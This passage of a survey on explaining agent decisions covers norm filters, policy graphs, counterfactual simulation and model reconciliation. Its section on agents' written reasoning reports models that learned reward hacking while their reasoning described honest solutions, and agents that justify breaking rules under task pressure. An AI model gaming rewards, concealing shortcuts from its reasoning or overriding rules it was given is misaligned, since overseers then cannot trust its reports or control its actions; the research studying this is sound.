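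Researchers therefore try to explain these agents from outside, by restricting what a policy may do, modelling its behaviour or running it in a simulator. Language models also write out reasons for their actions. These methods explain different things, and few explain how the agent reached its decision.

### Rules around a learned policy

*Normative Narrator* (Neufeld and van Berkel, 2026) adds a rule program to a simulated taxi that learned to drive by reinforcement learning. The taxi picks up a passenger in a small maze and earns a reward for delivering them to the right place. Rain can turn into a hurricane, and the map includes a shelter and a home that may be at risk of flooding.

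The rules are norms, which state what ought to be the case. Neufeld and van Berkel write them in deontic ASP, which adds obligations and prohibitions to ordinary ASP:

| Situation | What the norms imply |
|---|---|
| There is a hurricane | It counts as an emergency |
| The taxi is at the shelter, or at home with no flood risk | It counts as being in a safe place |
| The taxi has a passenger | It must be at the destination |
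| It must be at the destination but isn't | It must head towards the destination |
| There is an emergency | It must be in a safe place |
| It must be in a safe place but isn't | It must head towards one |

The taxi breaks the norm to be at the destination as soon as a passenger gets in, because it can't be there yet. The norm to head towards the destination then applies. An obligation that takes effect when the agent breaks another one is called a contrary-to-duty obligation.

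The narrator works as follows at each step:

1. It receives the taxi's state and a list of the available actions.
2. For each action, it works out which facts would hold if the taxi took it, and a solver computes an answer set that includes the resulting obligations and prohibitions.
3. It counts the violations. An obligation counts if the answer set does not contain what it requires, and a prohibition counts if the answer set contains what it forbids.
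4. It keeps the actions with the fewest violations. If several remain and they all break norms, it can compare the values behind those norms. Here it ranks safety above duty.
5. The taxi's learned policy chooses from the actions that are left.

In the main example, a passenger asks the taxi to go east to a hotel during a hurricane, and it goes west. Going west breaks three norms because the taxi is not in a safe place, not at its destination and not heading towards it. Going east or north would break no fewer norms and would also lead away from safety, so the ranking of values eliminates both. The explanation lists the facts and violations for each action and includes a trace from xclingo. The trace shows that the taxi had to head for a safe place because it was not yet in one, and that it needed to be in one because a hurricane counts as an emergency.

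This explains the whole decision because west was the only action left. If south had also led to the shelter, the narrator could have explained why east was ruled out, but not why the taxi chose west over south. It could truthfully have added only that the norms allowed both, because the choice between them would have come from the policy's learned estimates of future reward, which the norms do not describe.

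The narrator can also guide training. The agent may then take any action, but the narrator penalises it for choosing one that the filter would have removed. The norms explain why the agent received penalties, but they are weaker evidence about why it acts as it does after training. For example, a taxi might learn to head for the shelter whenever it rains, because hurricanes in training always began with rain. Citing the hurricane norm to explain that taxi's behaviour would be wrong, even during a hurricane.

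Obeying the norms also made the taxi less likely to deliver its passenger. Over 100 episodes, it succeeded 98% of the time without the narrator and 55% of the time with it. Some deliveries failed because the taxi waited in a safe place until the episode ended. The narrator reduced the average number of times per episode that the taxi failed to head for safety when it should have, from 6.97 to zero.

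Each explanation covers only one step. Neufeld and van Berkel point out that an agent sometimes learns to break a norm now to avoid breaking more later, and they leave such cases to future work. Problem size is another obstacle. Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler (2026), in *Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL*, observe that most promising methods for making agents sensitive to norms suit problems with fairly few states, and they adapt one such method to neural network policies.

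### A readable model of behaviour

The narrator needs access to the agent, which an outside auditor may not have. *Intention-aware policy graphs* (Gimenez-Abalos, Alvarez-Napagao and colleagues, 2024) explains agents using only observations of their behavior. The agents play Overcooked, a game in which two cooks share a kitchen. The cooks put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup, pour it into a dish and carry it to a serving counter.

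A person chooses a few statements that describe a state, such as "the agent is holding soup" or "the pot is empty". Each combination of statements that occurs in the observations becomes a node in the policy graph. A program then counts how often the agent took each action in each state and which state followed. These counts give the probability P(s′, a | s) that an agent in state s takes action a and ends up in state s′.

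Next, the person guesses what the agent might want. A desire d consists of a set of states S_d and an action a_d that would fulfil it there. To serve soup, for example, the agent must be holding soup and facing the counter, and the action is "interact". The agent's intention to fulfil d from state s is the probability that it will go on to do so:

I_d(s) = Σ P(p) × P(a_d | last state of p)

The sum covers every path p from s to a state in S_d, leaving out paths that fulfil the desire along the way. P(p) is the product of the probabilities of the path's steps. Suppose an agent holding soup walks to the counter 80% of the time and, once there, serves the soup 90% of the time. If it fails at either step, it never serves the soup. Its intention to serve is then 0.9 at the counter and 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 before it sets off.

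The person also sets a commitment threshold, such as 0.5, and the method attributes an intention to the agent only when the intention's value reaches that threshold. The method can then answer "what do you intend to do?" with the attributed intentions. For example, an agent that was about to pick up soup had an intention of 0.82 to serve it. To answer "how?", the method follows the most promising path through the graph, which in this example was interact, move right, move down, interact. To answer "why this action?", it reports how much the action is likely to raise the intention.

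The answer to the last question was that picking up the soup had a 0.99 probability of an expected increase of 0.01. This poorly explains an obviously useful action, and the definition makes such answers likely. The intention is already based on the agent's usual behaviour, so an action that the agent almost always takes can hardly raise the value.

Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues measure the interpretability and reliability of these explanations. Interpretability is the proportion of time that the method attributes at least one intention to the agent. Reliability is the probability that the agent will fulfil an attributed intention. Lowering the threshold for attributing intentions increases interpretability but reduces reliability.

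Each graph was built from 1,500 games of up to 400 steps. In the best case described, with a threshold of 0.5, an agent had an intention 77% of the time and fulfilled it with a probability of 91%. In a simpler kitchen, agents that specialised in serving had an intention only about 15% of the time, because they were apparently idle for most of the game. An agent that acted at random also scored well on reliability, because in a few states random moves were likely to fulfil a desire. But it was in those states less than 0.1% of the time, so a reliability score means little without the interpretability score.

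A graph can reveal behaviour that is not visible in the score. One pair of cooks earned an average of 102 points, yet one of the two was never in a position to fulfil any of the desires on the list, and its partner did all the work. In another run, an agent had no attributed intention for about 80 steps. The researchers looked more closely and found that it was stuck because its partner had not passed it a plate.

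Low interpretability may also mean that the person guessed the wrong desires. In a kitchen divided by a counter, one cook could reach neither the pot nor the serving counter, so desires to cook and serve explained none of its actions. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues suggest adding other desires, such as placing an onion on the counter for its partner. These desires are hypotheses, unlike the goals written into a BDI agent's program, and a high score shows only that they predict the agent's behaviour.

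The graph may also omit something that the agent's choices depend on. To check for this, the researchers ran a graph as a policy, choosing actions with the probabilities it had recorded. For one agent in the divided kitchen, the simplest graph scored zero, while the original pair had averaged 108 points. Once the graph included the partner's position, it did about as well as the original agent. But the choice of graph made little difference to that agent's interpretability and reliability, so these measures would not have revealed that the simplest graph lacked a fact the agent needed to play.

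In *Explaining Agent Intentions*, Montese (2026) also points out that the definition can give an agent a high intention either because the agent favours an outcome or merely because the environment makes that outcome easy to reach. She proposes also calculating the highest value the agent could achieve if it chose every action to fulfil the desire. If an agent could almost certainly serve the soup but rarely does, it probably isn't trying to. Montese and colleagues have applied the method to data from real driving, with desires such as stopping at a stop sign. They can use it to explain that a car stopped because it had a high intention to avoid collisions, and to identify unwanted behaviour such as ignoring stop signs.

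A policy graph can't properly answer "why not?" questions. If the agent never took an action in a certain state, the graph has no record of what would have followed. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues conclude that these questions require a causal model as well as observations.

### Asking a simulator

A simulator can supply the missing cases. Gyevnár, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Integrating Counterfactual Simulations with Language Models for Explaining Multi-Agent Behaviour*, describe AXIS, a system in which a language model investigates a driving scene by running altered versions of it. The model can use four commands:

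| Command | Effect |
|---|---|
| add | Adds a vehicle with a given starting point and goal |
| remove | Removes a vehicle from the start of the scene |
| whatif | Makes a vehicle perform a certain manoeuvre from a given time |
| what | Reports what a vehicle was doing at a given time |

When someone asks a question, AXIS proceeds as follows:

1. A program describes the scene in text, including what the vehicles did, and passes it to the language model with the question.
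2. The model chooses a command.
3. The simulator carries out the command and returns what happened. It also returns the reward of the vehicle in question, divided into parts where possible.
4. The model writes a provisional explanation that takes the result into account.
5. The second, third and fourth steps repeat until the model decides it has enough information or has used ten rounds. It then writes the final explanation.

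In one scene, vehicle 1 cuts in front of vehicle 0 and slows down to turn right, and vehicle 0 moves into the left lane. The user asks why vehicle 0 changed lanes. In a sample run, the language model first queries what vehicle 1 was doing, and the result is that it was moving into vehicle 0's lane. The model next removes vehicle 1 from the scene, and vehicle 0 stays in its lane. It then forces vehicle 0 to stay in its lane with vehicle 1 present, which makes the drive slower and less safe. The final explanation is that vehicle 0 changed lanes because vehicle 1 had blocked its path and slowed it down.

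The simulations affect the explanations. When GPT-4.1, one of the language models, received only a description of the scene, it explained that vehicle 1 had moved ahead and created space. With AXIS, it correctly explained that vehicle 0 was avoiding a conflict with vehicle 1.

However, the language model still chooses the experiments. In the sample run, it also concludes that a third vehicle had no influence, but it only queried what that vehicle was doing and did not test the conclusion by removing it. In another case, a model removed a vehicle it had not investigated before, and based its new explanation on that result alone, ignoring its earlier findings.

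Gyevnár and colleagues tried five language models on ten scenes with up to five vehicles. The explanations were weakest when another driver behaved irrationally or something was out of sight. The models never tested what would happen if a vehicle broke the rules of the road, apparently because they assumed every driver obeyed them. In one scene, a car stops because a vehicle with priority has stopped, which suggests that another vehicle is hidden behind a building. Although the prompts included a warning about possible hidden vehicles, the models either missed such causes or assumed every other vehicle was hidden.

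AXIS shows which changes to a scene would change the agent's behaviour. This is evidence about a learned policy if the simulator runs that policy, but if it runs an approximation, the experiments show what the approximation would do. Even with the right policy, finding that vehicle 0 would have lost speed by staying in its lane doesn't prove that it moved to save time. That inference is reasonable for the planners in these tests, which choose actions by their expected results, but a trained network might have learned to change lanes whenever a car appears close in front.

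### The agent's own written reasons

Many language models write out their reasoning before they act. This reasoning can mention goals, alternatives and doubts in ordinary language, so it resembles the record that Langley and colleagues wanted from an explainable agent. But the same network produces both the reasoning and the action, and nothing guarantees that the action follows from the reasons given.

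Training can stop a model's written reasoning from reflecting what it does. Suppose a developer penalises a model whenever its written reasoning mentions a shortcut. The model can avoid the penalty either by taking fewer shortcuts or by taking them without mentioning them. Someone who read only the written reasoning couldn't tell which had happened.

A model's written reasoning can fail to match its actions even when nobody penalises it for mentioning a shortcut. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* reports experiments in which models with openly available weights learned to cheat on their training tasks. Some of the training runs included a KL penalty, which discourages a model from writing too differently from how it wrote before training. In those runs, the models learned to cheat while their reasoning described solving the problem properly. This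 may be because reasoning about an honest solution was closer to what the models had written before training, so it incurred a smaller penalty.

A solver uses the same rules to choose its plan and to explain it, so if a designer deletes the rule about covered blocks, both the plan and the explanation change.

Difficult circumstances may also affect the reasons a model gives. Jiang and Tang (2026), in *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure*, study language-model agents that cannot easily finish a task without breaking a rule. For example, an agent may be forbidden to book flights when only a flight would meet the user's deadline. The agent should refuse. Jiang and Tang argue that, under such pressure, agents move from applying the rule to justifying an exception, and that models with more advanced reasoning do this more readily. In their preliminary test on travel planning, lengthening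 tasks beyond 50 steps reduced the proportion of requirements that agents met, as did making their tools unreliable.

A justification written under pressure may still be accurate. If an agent books the flight and writes that the deadline mattered more than the rule, this may be what determined its choice. But the text would look the same if the deadline had played no part.

### Comparing what an agent wrote with what it did

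An agent's actions provide a partial check on its written reasoning. *From Features to Actions* calls such reasoning "necessary but insufficient" and recommends linking each stated intention to the action that followed, the result and the change in the agent's state. If an agent writes that it will check a booking and then cancels it without looking, the log shows the mismatch. The paper proposes storing each explanation with the evidence for it and the results of any checks, such as whether the agent acts the same way when someone replays the run.

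To find out where whole runs go wrong, the researchers collected logs from a language-model agent that handled 50 airline customer-service tasks. A second language model, which was not shown whether each run had succeeded, checked each log against six requirements. These included choosing suitable tools, following a coherent plan and keeping an accurate account of the situation. An agent would fail to keep an accurate account if it changed a passenger's flight and then acted as though the old booking were still in place.

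Losing track of the situation was 2.7 times as common in failed runs as in successful ones. Runs in which this happened succeeded 37.5% of the time (6 of 16), compared with 73.5% (25 of 34) for the others. These percentages are rough estimates because there were so few runs. Runs with a tool-use mistake, however, succeeded more often than runs without one, perhaps because agents that attempted more complicated operations made more small mistakes and recovered from them.

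In the web-browsing tasks, the agent chose an unsuitable tool in about half of the failed runs and in none of the successful ones, although only two of the 33 runs succeeded. One wrong choice could make a browsing task fail, whereas the airline agent tended to fail as errors accumulated.

An engineer can use these results to choose which step to examine first. The log shows that the agent acted on out-of-date information about the booking after receiving the correct information, but it doesn't show why, because the cause lies inside the network.

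### When a language model writes the rules

A designer can also have a language model write the rules and a solver make the decision. Suppose the owner of the blocks robot says, "Pick up the orange block, and try not to stack anything." The model translates this into a goal and a constraint, and the solver finds a plan. The robot can then use all the methods for explaining a solver's plan, including tracing its beliefs and comparing the plan with alternatives.

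None of these methods can explain the translation. "Try not to stack anything" should become a weak constraint, which penalises stacking. The model might instead write a strict one:

```
← occurs(putdown(X, Y), I), block(Y)
```

As long as there is room on the table, both versions lead to the same plan, and nobody notices the mistake. When the table is full, the strict version leaves the robot with no plan. The robot explains that it can't pick up the orange block because it would have to stack the blue one, and stacking is forbidden. This explanation follows from its program, but the owner never forbade stacking.

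| Part of the decision | Can an algorithm trace it? |
|---|---|
| Turning the request into rules and facts | No |
| Finding a plan from the rules | Yes |
| Ruling out other plans or finding them worse | Yes |
| Carrying out the plan | Yes, if an ordinary program does it |

The translation is at least easier to inspect than a decision made inside a network, because the result is a short text. If the robot stores the owner's sentence beside the rule, someone who can read the rule may see that "try not to" has become a ban. For everyone else, the robot could translate the rule back into English. Using a language model for this is risky because it might repeat the owner's request instead of describing what the rule does. A fixed template for each kind of rule would avoid that problem.

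Examples would be even easier for the owner to check. The designer could ask the model for several translations and have the solver look for a situation in which they lead to different plans. Here it would find the situation where the table is full. The robot could then ask whether it should stack the blue block or leave the orange one alone, and the owner could answer without reading any rules. This works only if at least one of the translations is right. If they all omit that the robot can't lift a covered block, they will all lead to the same bad plan.

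Montese asks whether it is always possible to reliably explain an agent that includes a language model. In this arrangement, that depends on how much the model controls. If it only writes the rules, a person can check them, and everything after that is traceable. If it can also change or ignore the solver's plan, the trace explains what the solver recommended, which may not be what the robot did.

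## Turning a derivation into an answer for a particular listener

Someone who asks the blocks robot a question rarely wants to read the solver's trace, which consists of rules, conclusions and step numbers. Most people need only a small part of it, so the robot has to choose a few lines that suit the person asking and put them into words.

Suppose the robot picks up the blue block at step 0, and three people ask why: the developer who wrote its rules, the operator who told it to pick up the orange block, and a bystander who has just walked in. Combining Mota and Sridharan's search for a later action with a trace of the beliefs involved gives ten lines:

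| Line | Statement | Where it comes from | Who needs it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The orange block must be in the hand at step 3 | Goal | Developer, bystander |
| 2 | The robot picks up the orange block at step 2 | Plan | Developer |
| 3 | The robot can't pick up a block that has something on it | Executability condition | Developer, operator |
| 4 | The blue block is on the orange block at step 0 | Camera | All three |
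| 5 | The orange block is below the blue block at step 0 | State constraint, line 4 | Developer |
| 6 | The blue block is in the hand at step 1 | Causal law | Developer |
| 7 | The blue block is not on the orange block at step 1 | State constraint, line 6 | Developer |
| 8 | The orange block is not below the blue block at step 1 | Recalculated from line 7 | Developer |
| 9 | The blue block is not on the orange block at step 2 | Inertia, line 7 | Developer |
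| 10 | The orange block is not below the blue block at step 2 | Recalculated from line 9 | Developer |

The developer gets all ten lines, because any of the rules behind them could contain a mistake. The operator's answer is "The blue block was on the orange one, and I can't lift a covered block." To get there, the robot removes:

- lines 1 and 2, because the operator set the goal;
- line 5, because it repeats line 4 in other words;
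- lines 6 to 8, because anyone who watches the robot lift a block can see that the block has left its old place;
- lines 9 and 10, because they report only that nothing changed.

Line 3 stays because an operator who knows about this limit can clear the orange block beforehand next time.

The bystander's answer is "I have to pick up the orange block, and the blue block is on top of it." It includes the goal because the bystander doesn't know it. It omits line 2, which follows from the goal, and line 3, because most people will guess that a covered block is hard to pick up. The two short answers are equally long, but each contains a line that the other leaves out, so a single "level of detail" setting could not produce both.

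### Choosing and wording the lines

These removals follow the philosopher Paul Grice's 1975 advice for ordinary conversation. Most of them follow his maxim of quantity, which is to give as much information as the listener needs and no more. The maxim of relation is to be relevant, so the table omits the line about the robot emptying its hand at step 1, because that line explains the put-down. The maxim of quality is to assert only what one has evidence for, so a robot that has only inferred that someone moved a block should say so. The maxim of manner is to be clear and orderly, so "step 0" becomes "first".

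A designer can prepare the wording of an explanation by attaching text to the rules in advance. *A System for Explainable Answer Set Programming*, a 2020 paper on xclingo, describes annotations that label a rule or a conclusion with text, and others that select which conclusions to explain. The law for putting blocks down might have the label "The robot put % on %", and xclingo replaces each % with the relevant block. s(CASP) can produce text without labels, but that text reads like the program. In the donkey example, Eiter and colleagues show it producing "'sold' holds (for d), because 'donkey' holds (for d)".

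The solver never uses the labels, so nothing ensures that they match the rules. If a developer changes a rule so that the robot can lift a covered block when the block on top is light, but forgets to update the label, the robot will still explain that it can't lift covered blocks.

Templates can also cover whole answers. The robots that Olivares-Alarcos and colleagues describe use them to put the differences between two plans into sentences. The user can choose how much detail to hear, and the algorithm skips facts it has already stated.

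### Omitting and clustering details

Grice's maxims don't tell a program which details are unnecessary. Saribatur, Langer and Schmid (2026), in *The Dual Role of Abstracting over the Irrelevant in Symbolic Explanations*, define this exactly for ASP. They start with a program P and a set χ of situations that the program may have to deal with, each given as a set of facts F. A mapping m simplifies the program in two ways. It can omit a detail by treating it as true everywhere, or it can cluster several details by giving them one name. The details are irrelevant if, for every F in χ,

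m(AS(P ∪ F)) = AS(m(P) ∪ m(F)),

where AS stands for the answer sets of a program. In words, simplifying first and then solving must give the same result as solving first and then simplifying.

Suppose a robot can move only coloured blocks, and every block it may meet is coloured. Colour would appear in every trace without ever making a difference, so the explainer can omit it. Saribatur and colleagues illustrate clustering with a program that classifies flowers. A flower needs water if it grows in water or in mud, and nothing else in the program depends on which of the two it grows in. The explanation can therefore refer to a "water or mud" habitat.

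Whether a detail is irrelevant depends on χ. If somebody puts an unpainted block on the table, the robot leaves it alone because of its colour, and an explainer that had dropped colour could not give that reason.

Omitting details can also help explain why a problem has no solution. Eiter and colleagues add two statements to the program about the 25-year-old donkey: it can sing, and a donkey that can sing must be a musician. The program already forbids musicians over 21, so it now has no answer set. The conflict remains even after omitting whether the manager sells the donkey and whether the donkey counts as old. This kind of omission can add solutions but never remove them, so if the simplified program has none, neither does the original.

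To test whether such simplifications help people, Saribatur and colleagues ran an online experiment on classifying flowers, mushrooms and cacti. For each kind, participants saw two examples with explanations, such as why a cactus grows slowly. They then classified six new examples without explanations. One group saw full explanations, another saw explanations with clustered details, a third saw explanations with irrelevant details omitted, and a fourth saw explanations with both simplifications. The paper reports 99 participants, but the groups of 19, 19, 15 and 44 add up to 97.

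| Measure | Effect of the type of explanation | Significant differences between groups |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | p = 0.049 | Clustering beat full explanations (p = 0.009), and so did both together (p = 0.016) |
| Answer time | p = 0.001 | Both together were faster than full explanations (p = 0.018) and than clustering alone (p = 0.017) |
| Confidence | p = 0.19 | None |

Saribatur and colleagues conclude that clustering improves understanding and omission reduces effort. The evidence for clustering is more direct. Omission alone made no significant difference to accuracy or time, perhaps because only 15 people were in that group. The evidence for omission is that people answered faster when explanations had both simplifications than when they had only clustering. The overall effect on accuracy was also barely significant. Participants were learning a general rule from examples, which is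 a different task from understanding why a robot did something once.

### One run at three levels

Omitting and clustering details still leaves an explanation in the program's own terms. *A multi-level explainability framework for engineering and understanding BDI agents* (Yan, Burattini and colleagues, 2025) also changes the terms, describing the same run at an implementation level for developers, a design level for software designers and a domain level for users.

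Their example is the household robot that fetches beer, now with a health rule that limits its owner to ten beers a day. The owner asks for another, and the robot refuses. Here is how the run looks at each level, slightly shortened:

| Level | What the account contains | Answer to "why did the robot refuse?" |
|---|---|---|
| Implementation | Twelve events, including the start of a reasoning cycle, the arrival of a message, the choice of a plan and the joining of pieces of text | The program selected the plan whose condition is that the owner has had too much beer |
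| Design | The robot adopted the goal, found no applicable plan, formed an intention to handle the failure and sent a message | It intended to handle the failure of its goal |
| Domain | The robot received a request, found that the daily limit ruled it out and refused | The owner had reached the daily limit |

Each level i is a triple ⟨Eᵢ, bᵢ, ρᵢ⟩. Eᵢ is the set of events that can appear at that level. The function bᵢ links each event to the lower-level events it summarises. For example, "new intention" at the design level summarises "plan selected" followed by "intention created". The function ρᵢ maps each event to the events at the same level that explain it. Explanations must be consistent across levels. If one design event explains another, the implementation events summarised by the first must help explain those summarised by the second.

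The design-level answer is the least useful to the owner because it leaves out the limit. A designer could follow the links further back, but would learn only that no plan applied. In the prototype, the plan for handling the failure appears as "p__3", which doesn't describe what the plan does.

The domain level gives the best answer for the owner, but Yan and colleagues have not built it. To build it, someone would have to list the events that matter to users, along with their causes and the corresponding design events. The prototype can't answer why-not questions, and nobody has tested it with users. It also explains failures poorly. When the researchers deleted the step that opens the fridge, its explanation showed that the robot dropped its goal because it failed to get the beer, but not that the fridge was shut.

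### Explaining the difference between two models

Sorting people into developers, designers and users only roughly predicts what they know. The bystander in the blocks example might be a robotics engineer who knows all about covered blocks but doesn't know the robot's goal. Model reconciliation describes the listener more exactly. The agent stores its own model of the task and a second model of what the listener believes about it. An explanation is a set of changes to the listener's model after which the agent's decision makes sense.

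Chakraborti and colleagues introduced the idea for planning in *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (2017). Let π be the agent's plan, M the listener's model and M̂ the same model after the explanation. As *Online Explanation Generation for Human-Robot Teaming* (2019) sets out the definition, an explanation is complete if

cost(π, M̂) = cost*(M̂),

where cost* is the cost of the cheapest plan for the same goal. The listener then has no reason to expect a better plan. A minimally complete explanation achieves this with the fewest changes.

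Suppose a visitor knows that the robot has to pick up the orange block and can see the blue block on top of it. The visitor doesn't know that the robot can't lift covered blocks, that its hand holds only one block or that it avoids making stacks. If each action costs 1, the visitor's expectations depend on what the robot explains:

| What the visitor learns | Cheapest plan in the visitor's model | Cost |
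|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Pick up orange | 1 |
| The hand holds one block | Pick up orange | 1 |
| The robot can't lift covered blocks | Pick up blue, pick up orange | 2 |
| Both | Pick up blue, put it on the table, pick up orange | 3 |

The robot's plan costs 3, so it makes sense only after the visitor learns both facts, which together are the minimally complete explanation. The models also differ on the dislike of stacks, but with no third block on the table, this doesn't affect which plan has the lowest cost, so the robot can leave it out.

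Even after a complete explanation, the listener may learn something that raises new doubts about the plan. Suppose the visitor later notices that the robot has a second arm, but doesn't know it is broken. The visitor may then wonder why the robot didn't hold the blue block in one hand and pick up the orange one with the other. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024) calls an explanation monotonic if nothing else the listener could learn about the robot's model would make the plan look wrong again. Meeting this condition makes the explanation longer. In this case, the robot would also have to mention the broken arm.

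Sometimes the listener believes something false rather than lacking a true belief. *On Generating Monolithic and Model Reconciling Explanations in Probabilistic Scenarios* (2024) therefore treats an explanation as two sets of statements, one to add and one to withdraw. If the visitor thinks nothing is on the orange block, the robot has to replace that belief with the fact that the blue block is on it.

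### Finding out what the listener believes

The main objection to model reconciliation is that, as Krarup and colleagues point out, the original approach assumes the agent knows the listener's model, when in practice it has to guess. If the robot wrongly assumes the visitor knows that its hand can hold just one block at a time, it will mention only the rule about covered blocks. The visitor will still expect a plan with two actions and won't understand why the robot put the blue block down.

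One approach is to use the listener's questions to work out what they don't know. *Hierarchical Expertise-Level Modeling for User Specific Robot-Behavior Explanations* (2018) starts from a list of facts that the listener may not know. It represents each possible listener by removing some of those facts from the robot's model. In the paper's example, a person watching a rover may not know about its energy needs, its storage limits or both. The listener proposes alternative plans, and the robot explains the facts that rule them out.

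The same method works for the visitor. A visitor who asks "Why didn't you just take the orange block?" doesn't know the rule about covered blocks. One who asks "Why didn't you keep hold of the blue one while you took the orange one?" doesn't know that the hand can hold only one block. The robot can answer each question with only the missing fact.

Krarup and colleagues avoid modelling the listener, since their planner works directly from the person's question. Yan and colleagues also mention work that explains BDI agents through dialogue, which helps locate where the user and the agent disagree.

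Dialogue reveals a gap in the listener's knowledge only if the gap leads them to ask a question. A bystander who thinks the robot is tidying up may hear that the blue block was on top of the orange one, find this reasonable and leave with the wrong idea of what it was doing. A robot that talks to strangers should therefore state its goal even if nobody asks. The robot also can't identify a gap unless the missing fact is on its list. If a visitor believes that the robot is under remote control, no model in the family will match, whatever the visitor asks.

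### Language models as translators

Templates produce a separate sentence for each reason, and eight such sentences in a row do not make an argument. A language model can join them up and adapt the wording to the listener. Lera-Leri, Bistaffa and colleagues (2026), in *Constraint Reasoning and Large Language Models Join Forces*, give it only this job and leave the reasoning to a solver. One of their applications plans university degrees. When a student asks why Programming Fundamentals is not in semester 4, the system does the following:

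1. It adds the constraint that the course must be in semester 4, and requires the new plan to be at least as good as the original.
2. If no such plan exists, the solver finds a minimal set of constraints that conflict.
3. A template turns each constraint into a sentence.
4. The system links any two constraints that involve the same decision, which produces a "graph of reasons".
5. A language model writes an answer from the sentences and the links.

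Here the question conflicts with eight constraints. Programming Fundamentals is a prerequisite for two other courses, and the student needs one of those before a compulsory course on operating systems. Those two courses run only in spring, and operating systems runs only in autumn. If the student took Programming Fundamentals in semester 4, they could take one of the two courses in semester 6 at the earliest, and the degree would end before the next autumn.

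The language model mentioned all eight reasons when it had the links, but only three when it had the sentences alone. Over 130 questions about degree plans and project schedules, the links raised the average share of reasons mentioned from 64% to 84% for degrees and from 69% to 85% for schedules. They made little difference when there were fewer than five reasons. The test used GPT-4o, which is now old, so newer models may need less help. The text also wasn't especially easy to read. By a standard formula based on sentence and word length, readers would need about 21 years of education to understand the answers about degrees.

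Without the solver, the language model could give a false reason. Lera-Leri and colleagues asked why Programming Fundamentals was not in semester 3, which would have been just as good as the planned semester. Given the plan and the course data, GPT-4o answered that semester 3 would break the timing of other courses. Its answer relied on the question's assumption that there must be a reason. The solver finds no conflict, so the full system reports that semester 3 is equally good.

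The share of reasons mentioned measures omissions, not inventions. Rodriguez, Pozanco and Borrajo (2026), in *Cycle-Consistent Neural Explanation of Formal Verification Certificates*, describe a check that covers both. Their certificates are formal records of whether a system has a required property. One model explains a certificate C in English, and another, which sees only the English, tries to reconstruct the certificate as C′. An ordinary program then compares the facts F in the two:

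soundness = |F(C) ∩ F(C′)| / |F(C′)|

completeness = |F(C) ∩ F(C′)| / |F(C)|

Suppose the blocks robot's derivation contains three facts: it has to pick up the orange block, the blue block is on it, and the robot can't lift covered blocks. The language model writes, "I have to pick up the orange block, but the blue one was on it, and I like a tidy table." The reconstruction also has three facts, two of them correct, so soundness and completeness are both 2/3. Leaving out the fact about covered blocks may be sensible, but no listener should be given the invented fact about the tidy table. Rodriguez and colleagues therefore require perfect soundness but let the right degree of completeness vary with the certificate and the audience.

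Among all 16 pairings of four language models, the best produced fully sound results for 76.1% of 420 certificates. The models misspelled names, left items out of long lists and assigned facts to the wrong part of a proof. A small network trained for the task, which copies names directly from the certificate, reached 90.0%. The comparison favours the small network, because it could produce up to 37 versions of an explanation and use the check to help choose among them. With a single fixed setting, it reached only 61.7%. This suggests generating several translations and using the check to discard those that fail.

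A correct explanation can fail the check. The trained network that reconstructs certificates made mistakes on 3.6% of explanations known to be correct. A bad explanation that passes is harder to detect, since a network may reconstruct the right facts from an ambiguous sentence that would mislead a person.

*Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett, 2026) applies the idea in the other direction, to language models that turn English into logic. The model translates a statement into logic, back into English, and into logic again, and a formal tool tests whether the two logical versions are equivalent. If they aren't, the system looks for the step that went wrong and tries to repair it. In tests on two Texas legal codes, rules that failed the equivalence check had drifted further from their original meaning than rules that passed.

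This check would help with the owner who asked the blocks robot to try not to stack anything, but it could miss the mistake described earlier. If the model first turns the request into a strict ban, the English version will be "Never stack blocks". Translating that back into logic gives the same ban, so the two logical versions agree even though both are wrong.

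## Whether an explanation is true to the agent

An explanation drawn from an agent's rules can be false in three ways, and a test that detects one of them may miss the others.

An explanation may not follow from the agent's program. Suppose the blocks robot explains that it lifted the blue block because the table was full. If nothing in its program implies that the table was full, the explanation is false even if the table was in fact full. The error may come from a fault in the explanation tool or from a language model embellishing the wording.

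The program may not have produced the behaviour. Suppose the robot plans to put the blue block on the table, but the gripper slips and the block lands there anyway. The explanation "I put it down to free my hand" follows from the program, but the robot did not put anything down. The same problem arises if a neural network overrides the solver but the explainer still reports the solver's plan. Mota and Sridharan put their robot's error rate in handling objects at about 15%, so such cases may not be rare.

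The program may also misdescribe the world. If the blue block is standing just behind the orange one, the camera may wrongly detect it as being on top. The robot then lifts the blue block because it believes the orange one is covered. An explanation that cites this belief is faithful, because that belief produced the decision. But the statement "the blue block was on the orange one" is false. "I thought the blue block was on the orange one" would be both faithful and true.

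### What a proof of soundness covers

A method for generating explanations is sound if every explanation it returns is correct, and complete if it can return every correct one. Cabalar and Muñiz (2023), in *Model Explanation via Support Graphs*, prove both properties for the method behind the second version of xclingo. They define a correct explanation as a support graph without cycles. xclingo finds these graphs with a second ASP program, which takes the finished answer set as input. This program can apply a rule only after deriving the rule's positive conditions, and it must choose exactly one rule for each conclusion. The proof shows that the second program's answer sets match the explanations one to one.

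The proof rules out the explanation about the full table, as long as the software implements the method correctly and nobody rewords the result. It cannot rule out the slip or the misplaced block, because it concerns only the program, the answer set and the graph. Alviano and colleagues prove that xASP2's minimal set of assumptions always exists, but this result is also about the program. Finkbeiner and Siber's algorithm for checking explainability examines a finite model of a system, so its result applies to the real system only if the model is accurate.

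Completeness means that the method can find every explanation that fits its definition, but an individual explanation may still omit something that mattered. For example, xclingo's graph for the old donkey leaves out that the donkey was not a musician, although the sale depended on it.

### Reasons reconstructed after the search

A solver finds a plan by guessing some conclusions, working out what follows, and backtracking when it finds a contradiction, so it does not reach the plan in the order an explanation presents. Fandinno and Schulz (2018), in *Answering the "why" in Answer Set Programming*, point out that this "guess and check" procedure suggests only one answer to why an answer set is a solution, which is that it meets the requirements for being one. Most tools therefore build their explanations afterwards, from the finished answer set. Pontelli, Son and Elkhatib (2008), in *Justifications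 for Logic Programs under Answer Set Semantics*, call the result an off-line justification.

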